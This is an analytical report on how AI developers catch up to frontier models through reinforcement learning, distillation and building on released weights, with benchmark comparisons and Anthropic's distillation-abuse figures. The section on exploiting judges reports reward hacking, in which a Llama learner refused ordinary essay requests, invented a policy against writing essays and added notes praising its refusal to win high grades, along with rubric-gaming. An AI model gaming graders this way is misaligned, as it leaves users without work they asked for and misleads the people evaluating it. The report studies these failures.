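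Even if later training only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, a competitor can gain a lot from it, since customers normally see only one answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, one 7-billion-weight base model solved 28.5% on the first attempt and 78.5% within 256 attempts. GRPO training raised the first-attempt score to 39.6%, little more than a fifth of the way to 78.5%. Better methods could raise it much further without adding any ability. On this view, though, they couldn't enable the model to solve frontier problems that the released version never solves.

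### What the base model has to know already

One reply is that such training runs are too short. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that training for much longer can take a model beyond its base. But longer training doesn't always do this. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-weight model from the OlympiadBench example for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. The last 15 passes raised its first-attempt score on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

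They blame the way standard training is spread across problems. Their learner wrote eight answers to each problem. A learner that gets one in eight right is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but does make the learner's most common solutions more likely and others less likely. Problems that the learner solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% of the training to 64% by the end.

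The researchers also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the problems that the base model could solve became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. GRPO provides no training signal in such cases because it scores answers relative to each other. Here, each wrong answer got a fixed reward of −1, so training made those answers less likely and other answers more likely.

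Chen and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can add something, but not that it adds much. The best method they tried raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME contest from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On their other three tests, the gain was 0.4 points or less. They used only 7-billion-weight models and one set of training problems.

*KARL* reports larger gains in search. After three rounds of training, one version did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16. In another experiment, the training excluded questions that the original had failed on all 16 attempts, and the trained model still solved 37% of them at least once. Many of these questions may have been within the original's reach, however, because a model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing it 16 times in a row. The trained model also retrieved 37%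 more distinct documents in one set of searches, which is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025; a different Yue) offers an explanation for why the experiments disagree. The researchers built tiny models, with 100 million weights, so that they could control all the pre-training data, which consisted of word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, because the models could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were far too hard.

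The pre-training also had to include a small amount of material on the subject. When Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into a new setting, reinforcement learning carried the skill over if that setting had made up 1% of the pre-training, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less. These results come from very small models and artificial problems, but they agree with theoretical work. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites findings that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

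The two sides may partly be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simpler ones and combining them. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the problem 60% of the time. The model looks much more capable, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

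Researchers have not settled the dispute. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concluded that this training changes a model's final choice of output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The same month, *What Broke & Why* reported that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop may come from a single problem, since the two scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

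The released model's pre-training matters more to a competitor than the number of later training steps. If the model occasionally solves the problems that frontier models solve reliably, reinforcement learning can improve it a great deal. If it never does, the competitor should first give it solutions to copy or more pre-training in that field. A competitor might also gain more from a base model than from one that its developer has already post-trained. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning from a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 (success on a single attempt) and pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts). When the model had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable.

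### When the learner exploits the judge

Training a model with a judge rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including bad answers it scores highly by mistake. The model's scores can then keep rising after its answers have started to get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a learner improves before this happens. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model, with 6 billion weights, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its verdicts and used these as judges. The learner's scores from its judge kept rising, while its true quality rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was roughly

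R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in true quality and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained learner and its starting model, a measure of how far it has changed. The constants α and β describe the strength of the improvement and of the decline. The peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true quality peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.4. If training continues to d = 7.4, the whole gain is gone.

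Larger judges had about the same α but a smaller β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.8. A better judge lets the learner improve for longer but doesn't prevent the decline. Penalising the learner for drifting from its starting model didn't help either, because it had the same effect as stopping training early. DPO may not avoid the problem, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found a similar rise and fall in direct methods that use no reward model.

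*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models as judges. The researchers treated scores from the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 9, as the true measure of quality. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights to reproduce those scores, then had them grade three learners with 4 to 8 billion weights. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most learners eventually got a perfect 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics made one judge more accurate but did not prevent the decline.

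With judges that reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which seemed to solve the problem. But the researchers read the Llama learner's answers and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, made up a policy against writing essays, and added a note saying the refusal was correct. It used this strategy in over 100 answers that they checked. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick.

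The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2. This 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and slightly behind OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. On difficult prompts, a version trained on pairwise comparisons came within a point of o3. The small open-weight model had learned to deceive the judge, and its scores made it look as if it had almost reached the previous year's frontier. Claims that a competitor has caught up therefore need support from tests that aren't graded by a model.

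Even with a frontier judge and a good rubric, a learner can cover every point the rubric rewards while its answers become less accurate, relevant or concise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its base model when frontier judges used the rubric, but lost when frontier judges compared the answers without one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by hiding a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the learner to score well with a standard template.

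Training with an answer key removes the need for a judge, but someone has to write the key. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, which compared models' ability to judge programs with their ability to write tests for them, Chen and colleagues also trained learners with answer keys written by a model. On a task with exact answers, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with a complete key. On a vocabulary task it was 18.5 points lower, though the reference dictionary was itself incomplete. The keys were faulty mainly because they left out correct answers, so the learner was penalized for giving them.

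A competitor can get most of the benefit of training with a flawed judge by stopping when the model's answers are near their best. The judge's scores won't show when that is, so the competitor also needs an independent check, such as expert ratings of a sample of answers or a set of problems with reliable answer keys.

### The cost of practice

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the model being trained has to write its own answers. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled 53 billion tokens, about 13 times as many as in the examples DeepSeek used to train the copies of R1.

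Practice on harder problems takes more computing power, because the model needs more attempts for each correct answer. Each attempt can also be long, and some searches in *KARL* took 150 to 200 steps. A competitor with little computing power therefore has the most difficulty training its model on the long, hard tasks where frontier models are furthest ahead.

If the competitor runs the judge itself, the judge needs chips too. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 chips to train each learner and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours in the longest runs. That is 7,680 GPU-hours, or about $32,000 at the hourly price the Stanford group paid per chip for Alpaca. Pairwise comparisons took about six times as long. Those learners had at most 8 billion weights, and a model the size of Kimi K3 would need far more chips.

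Copying can replace some of this practice. Interconnects calls it a shortcut to more computing power, because a competitor can pay for another model's output as needed instead of committing to a large cluster. It estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Copied solutions can also raise the weaker model's success rate, so it later needs fewer attempts per correct answer. But it still has to make those attempts on chips that the competitor owns or rents, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI have far smaller computing budgets than Anthropic.

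### Can a learner surpass its teacher?

A model that copies all of one teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, has no obvious way to surpass the teacher. It has a better chance if something other than the teacher checks which answers are right.

Answer keys and program tests can help a model surpass the teacher model whose outputs it trains on. A competitor can ask the teacher for several solutions to each problem and keep only the correct ones. If the teacher solves half the problems on its first attempt and 90% within 16 attempts, the learner gets correct solutions to 90% of them. The learner can then practise on its own, with its answers checked against the same key. R1-Zero came within about a point of o1 on AIME without a stronger model's help, so the teacher's level is not a fixed limit on tasks like these. The learner's pre-training and the competitor's computing power still limit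 how much it can improve.

When there is no answer key, a model can sometimes surpass the model that judges its answers, because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. R1 outscores V3, which supplied preferences for its training, though answer keys probably account for most of R1's lead. Improvement stops when the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones, or when the model being trained finds a way to get high scores without giving better answers. This can happen while that model is still much weaker than the judge. For example, the Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained got high scores from a much more capable model by refusing to answer.

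A model that learns from several teachers can score higher on average than any of them. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 90, so both average 75. A learner that copies the better teacher in each subject and reaches nine-tenths of its score averages 81. It is still behind the better teacher in both subjects, so this would raise its position on a combined index more than its ability to do the hardest work in either field. Mixing teachers can also do harm, as Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the learner worse.

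Claude Sonnet was for a time Anthropic's flagship model, ahead of Claude Opus. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the version was Sonnet 3.5 and says much of its success came from Anthropic distilling it well from Opus checkpoints, which are versions of Opus saved during training. He gives no source for this, and newer models often overtake older ones for other reasons. But if he is right, a commercial model has already surpassed the model it was distilled from.

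Anthropic owned both models, so unlike an outside competitor, it could use unreleased versions of the teacher and see the probability the teacher gave to every token. Lambert says that frontier developers keep some models for internal use to generate training data. A competitor could therefore overtake the model it rents and still be behind the unreleased model its rival is using to train the next release. Lambert thinks it is unlikely but not impossible that Chinese developers will pass the American frontier through distillation, and that much would depend on when each side releases its models.

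## Who has built near-frontier models on another developer's released weights?

Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, has come closest to the frontier this way. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model trained from weights that Moonshot AI had released less than two months earlier. Only one of the rival models Cursor tested scored higher on Cursor's own benchmark. NVIDIA had done something similar with Meta's Llama in 2025, and a university group had done so on a far smaller scale with Alibaba's Qwen. These models came near the frontier in a few fields, mainly mathematics, science and programming. The companies that make the leading open-weight models seem to pre-train their own, so a rival's weights explain much less of their progress.

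### Qwen2.5 and a thousand worked solutions

Researchers at Stanford and several other institutions, including Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, built the cheapest example, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. They collected 59,029 questions, over half of them from one public set of mathematics problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. From these they chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. To select for difficulty, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the answers of two Qwen models and dropped every question that either model got right. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

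They also made the finished model reason for longer. When it was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to correct a mistake.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 contest from 26.7% to 50.0%, and the extra thinking raised it to 56.7%. Gemini scored 60.0%, so g, the share of the gap to the stronger model that the method closed, was 0.70 without the extra thinking and 0.90 with it. Qwen's final score also beat the 44.6% of o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in the same month that Alibaba released Qwen2.5. In contest mathematics, then, four months and about seven GPU-hours were enough to pass the frontier as of the base model's release. On the GPQA science questions, Qwen rose from 49.0% to 59.6% but remained below o1-preview's 73.3%.

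The examples probably helped Qwen make better use of mathematics it had already learned. Nearly half of them had wrong answers, and training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. R1's solutions improved Qwen models of the same size more. Bespoke Labs reached 63.3% with 17,000 of them, and DeepSeek reached 72.6% with its 800,000 examples. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from a better teacher and how much from more examples.

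### Llama-Nemotron Ultra

NVIDIA worked with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B-Instruct, which Meta had released in July 2024. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how NVIDIA first shrank it. The company trained several more efficient replacements for each layer to imitate the original, then used an optimiser to choose the combination that lost the least quality within set limits on speed and memory. This cut the model from 405 to 253 billion weights, so that it fits on eight H100 chips. NVIDIA then trained it on another 153 billion tokens to recover lost quality.

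NVIDIA then trained the model to imitate DeepSeek's R1, fine-tuning it on a dataset that included about 3.9 million examples of long reasoning generated by R1. That is almost five times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its own models to imitate R1.

The last major step was reinforcement learning, mostly on science problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a weaker model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, only had to check whether each final answer matched the key. This stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours on 576 H100 chips, or roughly ten days.

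| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B-Instruct | 43.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | Not given |
| After copying R1 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| After reinforcement learning (the final Ultra) | 76.0 | 80.8 | 72.5 | 66.3 |
| *R1, for comparison* | 71.5 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |

On GPQA, g was 0.82 after fine-tuning on R1's output and 1.16 after reinforcement learning, which means that NVIDIA's model overtook R1. NVIDIA says that the fine-tuning could bring the model close to R1 but not past it. The model's lead on the other three tests is small. One percentage point on AIME 2024 is less than one problem, and NVIDIA chose which version of the model to keep partly by its scores on some of these benchmarks, which inflates the results a little. R1 stayed ahead on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, by 92.0 to 87.0.

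Ultra, which an outside developer built on an older Meta model, also came close to o1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Muennighoff and colleagues list o1's score as 77.3%. Ultra scored higher than Meta's newer Llama 4 models, Maverick (69.8%) and the larger Behemoth (73.7%).

NVIDIA's result supports the one-year claim less than it appears to, because the claim is about weaker models and Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model when Meta released it. NVIDIA kept an ageing model near the frontier after leading models had adopted long reasoning.

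*Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) dates NVIDIA's release of Ultra to 7 April 2025, about eight and a half months after Llama 3.1. R1 had come out only that January, so NVIDIA must have copied R1's reasoning and done the reinforcement learning in under three months. For most of the time between the releases of Llama 3.1 and R1, NVIDIA had a strong base model but no open model with long reasoning to copy.

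### Composer 2

Cursor had a commercial reason to build on another developer's weights. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which leaves it little control over prices.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, but users spotted references to it. Moonshot confirmed on 20 March that Cursor was using K2.5 as the foundation under a commercial agreement (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

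Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product, where the model searched a project, edited files and ran commands. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, and gave further rewards for style and communication.

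The main text of the Composer 2 report doesn't name a stronger model as a teacher or judge. It also doesn't explain what scored the parts of the reward that program tests can't check, such as coding style, so any role stronger models played is undisclosed.

The table shows Cursor's results, with each developer's own figure in brackets where Cursor gives one. Developers run their models in different harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and instructions), and the choice of harness can change scores considerably. Cursor took Claude's main Terminal-Bench figure from the public leaderboard and measured the others in its own harness.

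| Model | Released | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | January 2026 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48.4 | 73.8 (76.2) | 52.1 (59.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 (62.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

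Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the leading models when Moonshot released K2.5. According to Cursor's main figures, Composer 2 beat both on two tests and was 0.1 points behind Opus 4.5 on the third. In under two months, Cursor had caught up in coding to where the frontier stood when K2.5 was released.

Composer 2 does less well on the developers' own figures, which put it slightly behind GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 points behind Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so Cursor's extra training may have added less than a point there.

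The large gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work sessions. The test's advantages are that other developers can't have trained on its tasks and that a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two SWE-bench sets. But Cursor designed both the training tasks and the test, and Composer 2, unlike its rivals, was trained in the harness that Cursor used for testing.

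These results cover only programming, where catching up may be easier than in other fields. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects coding to be the only field where open-weight models stay close behind, because public code is plentiful and programs are easy to check.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor used far more computing power than NVIDIA's or Stanford's methods might suggest. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). (The Decoder reports that he said a quarter of the pre-training.) Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵, or three times as much as Moonshot had used.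 Cursor's addition would be about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

On these numbers, pre-training an equivalent base would have raised Cursor's computing bill by a third. It would also have taken time, and Cursor would have had to pay for the usual failed trials. The release was a real help, but a company without Cursor's resources couldn't have produced Composer 2 from the same weights.

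Cursor's experiments also bear on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Cursor found that the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that results on single attempts improved while results over many attempts got worse. In another experiment, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pre-training on code. The better a copy had become at predicting Cursor's own code, the more it gained from the same reinforcement learning. This supports the view that a competitor should improve the base model's knowledge before starting reinforcement learning.

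By 18 May 2026, Cursor had released Composer 2.5, which also starts from Kimi K2.5 (Digital Applied, 2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. It also used on-policy distillation, with the model as its own teacher. When the model makes a bad tool call, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point and has the model with the hint teach the model without it. This technique doesn't require a stronger teacher, although a stronger model could have helped write the hints or the tasks.

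According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 77.8%. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 69.3%, 13.4 points behind GPT-5.5 at 82.7%. Two months earlier, Composer 2 had trailed OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 by the same margin, so Cursor's 7.6-point improvement on this test brought it no nearer to the frontier. Cursor has since announced a larger model, which it plans to build with SpaceXAI using ten times as much computing power.

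### How long each model took

| New model | Base and its release | What stronger models contributed | Level reached | Months since the base | Frontier by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (universities), January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba), September 2024 | Gemini wrote 1,000 solutions; Claude helped select the questions | 56.7% on AIME 2024, above o1-preview (44.6%) | About 4 | o1 at 74.4%, R1 at 79.8% |
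| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA), April 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | R1 wrote about 3.9 million solutions | 76.0% on GPQA, above R1 (71.5%) | About 8.5 | o1 at 77.3%; OpenAI released o3 nine days later |
| Composer 2 (Cursor), March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI), January 2026 | Undisclosed | 61.3% on CursorBench, above GPT-5.2 (56.5%) | Under 2 | GPT-5.4 at 63.9% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor), May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI), January 2026 | None named as teacher; the model learned from a hinted copy of itself | 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, level with Claude Opus 4.7 (69.4%) | Under 4 | GPT-5.5 at 82.7% |

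Each of the four models matched or beat leading models on at least one test within a year of its base model's release. These are all successes, though, and a company has little reason to publish a report on a failed attempt.

In none of the four cases is there evidence that most of the improvement came from a stronger judge. The improvement came mainly from copied reasoning for s1 and from copying and an answer key for Ultra, while Cursor relied on more pre-training and a great deal of practice. A stronger judge may have contributed to Cursor's rewards, but there is no evidence that it did.

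The table also can't show how the new models compare with the frontier in general, because its results are for particular skills. Moonshot's next model gives some idea of how much harder broad progress is. Kimi K2.6, which has the same architecture as K2.5, came out twelve weeks after it and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 3.4 points higher. The best closed model when K2.5 came out in January, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 154.2. So by April, Moonshot, which knew the model better than anyone, had closed a little over half the gap to the January frontier. By its own measurements, Cursor had already closed nearly all of that gap in coding, in less time.

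Kimi K3 could be a better starting point than any of these bases. Shortly after its launch in July 2026, Lambert predicted in *Open models recap* that companies could very likely train it to match Claude Opus and GPT models in many specialised fields. His guest Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, warned that the training would be very hard because just loading K3 fills a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Lambert guessed that adapting the surrounding software to such a large model might take users an extra month, which would delay a competitor's start.

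### Did the leading Chinese developers start from a rival's weights?

The open-weight developers nearest the frontier are mostly Chinese, and their best models don't appear to be built on another developer's weights. DeepSeek made R1 from its own base model. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses two attention designs of the company's own. Weights work only in the architecture they were trained for, and Moonshot calls K3 the first open model of about 3 trillion weights, so there was no rival's model of that shape to download. Size alone isn't proof, because a developer can expand a smaller model into a larger one. But Digital Applied puts the training of K2.5 at 15.5 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as NVIDIA used to repair its shrunken Llama, and a company that started from finished weights would be unlikely to need so many.

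The evidence for Zhipu AI is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that its GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10²⁴. That is what one would expect if Zhipu AI had pre-trained the model itself, but a compute estimate can't show whose weights the company started with.

These companies do take designs and methods from each other. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, so Cursor had to work with that design to train the model further. A model produces each token using stored information about all the earlier ones, which takes up a lot of memory for long texts. DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. Cursor also helped to write code for attention layers with particular dimensions, which it says engineers call "the DeepSeek shapes". Moonshot had evidently adopted DeepSeek's published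 design and trained its own weights for it.

The training method GRPO also came from DeepSeek. NVIDIA used it for Ultra, and Cursor used a modified form.

A developer can publish such ideas in a paper without releasing any weights, and other companies can keep using them if it later stops releasing models. Lambert sees this sharing as a major strength of the Chinese companies, because good ideas become standard sooner. But weight releases often include more than a paper would. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot released K3's weights along with tools for running agents at scale and some of the code it uses to run attention efficiently. A competitor could benefit from the tools and code without using the weights.

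Lambert and Brand gave other reasons why Chinese developers keep up. They thought the companies had gained a lot of computing power in the preceding months, from Chinese chips and by getting around American export controls. The companies also have far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more chips for training, and they seem to be buying more training data from outside suppliers. These are well-informed impressions, but Brand said outsiders couldn't tell how much the bought data mattered. If Lambert and Brand are broadly right, the lag of a few months between open-weight models and the frontier mostly reflects what well-equipped companies can do with their own base models.

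### When does a release speed anyone up?

A release speeds up a competitor only if it beats the best base that the competitor already has. Call this the marginal test. Suppose that r is the newly released model, b is the best alternative (whether the competitor made it or downloaded it), and U(x) is the level that the competitor can reach in a year of further training from model x. What the release adds is

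max(0, U(r) − U(b))

The result can't be negative, because a competitor is free to ignore a release.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good test case. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, eleven days after Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3-235B.

| Model | Released | ECI | Confidence interval | Estimated training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | 139.19–148.16 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
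| Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | 142.32–152.99 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.79 | 135.32–148.00 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.00, which was 9.2 points above gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 above Qwen3. If a year of training added 7 points to either model (a hypothetical figure), Qwen3 would pass GPT-5's score and gpt-oss-120b would not. A competitor would then use Qwen3, and OpenAI's release would have added nothing. OpenAI's release also saved competitors little pre-training, since Alibaba had just released the weights of a model that took about the same amount of computation.

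The two scores' intervals overlap between 142.3 and 148.0, so gpt-oss-120b may have been as good as Qwen3 or better. Some of the error is common to both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than the overlap suggests, but it doesn't establish which model was better.

Artificial Analysis's index reverses that order, scoring gpt-oss-120b at 61 with long reasoning and Qwen3 at 57, according to Understanding AI's December 2025 guide, *The best Chinese open-weight models*. The guide describes OpenAI's model as excellent at reasoning but weak on facts. It answered only 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-5.1 got about 50%. This weakness matters more in a base for further training than in a finished product, because later training adds facts less easily than reasoning. Both indexes score models as their developers released them, which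 may be a poor guide to how well they respond to further training.

The best alternative also differs between competitors. Understanding AI's writer spoke to several people whose organisations couldn't use Chinese models because of compliance rules or worries about their brand, and judged gpt-oss-120b almost certainly the most capable American open-weight model. For those organisations, it may well have been better than anything they had. Some American companies do use Chinese models, though, as Cursor did when it chose Kimi K2.5. And gpt-oss-120b may have been more useful as a grader than as a base to build on, since it graded professional work almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer applying the test would have to consider both uses.

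By the same test, even Kimi K2.5 was replaceable. It led the open-weight models in January 2026, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was less than two points behind it on Epoch AI's index. Two weeks later Zhipu AI released GLM-5, which beat K2.5 on all three tests in Cursor's comparison. Cursor had picked K2.5 for other qualities, including its speed and how well it predicted the company's code. Cursor needed a strong open-weight base, but it could probably have built a similar model on DeepSeek-V3.2 or GLM-5, perhaps a little later, if Moonshot hadn't released K2.5.

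NVIDIA also had an alternative in R1, whose weights were free to download and which scored 71.5% on GPQA without any work by NVIDIA. But Llama, once NVIDIA had shrunk it, ran faster than R1 and on cheaper hardware.

Releasing the weights of a model weaker than Kimi K3 now gives little to a company that can run and retrain K3. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Companies with fewer chips may still prefer a smaller model that is easier to work with. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, for example, has about a trillion weights and, in Lambert's words, "decent but not frontier scores", but its makers are trying to make it easy to fine-tune.

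## How much of the catch-up depends on access to the stronger model?

The argument's second premise is that a competitor has access to a stronger model. Moonshot AI appears to have built Kimi K3 without a rival's weights, but Anthropic says the company heavily used its paid model, Claude. The most detailed estimate is that losing such access would set Chinese developers back about six and a half months, doubling their lag. That estimate is based on little evidence, and the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026 have only begun to test it.

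### What Anthropic says the companies took

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and tasks where the model uses tools. DeepSeek's requests were more mixed. It had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and reword replies on politically sensitive subjects so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

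The grades can't have supported much training if DeepSeek used them directly. Even if every exchange was a grade, 150,000 exchanges would cover only 18,750 prompts at eight graded answers per prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, which trained a model with only 7 billion weights, needed about 320,000 grades for one pass through its prompts. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks that DeepSeek was trying out rubrics on a small scale and that the exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model.

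But DeepSeek could have got more from the grades by training its own reward model on them. It had trained the reward model for R1 on only 66,000 comparisons, so 150,000 grades from a better judge would have been a useful dataset, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grades.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger totals.

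| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning to train Qwen models; help with AI research |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering its own customers; training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering its own customers; training data |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collecting and cleaning reasoning; judging answers; writing tasks and tests |
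| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Training data; judging answers |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. Its two-week total was 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax of acquiring other people's conversations with Claude, but gives no totals for either company.

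Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Some of the other uses may have helped more than one would expect from their numbers. Alibaba had Claude help build practice environments for its models' reinforcement learning, and Zhipu AI had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also collected another American model's solutions to hacking exercises and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. A competitor that uses one model to produce answers and another to grade them can discard the bad answers before training on the rest.

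### Corroboration and replies

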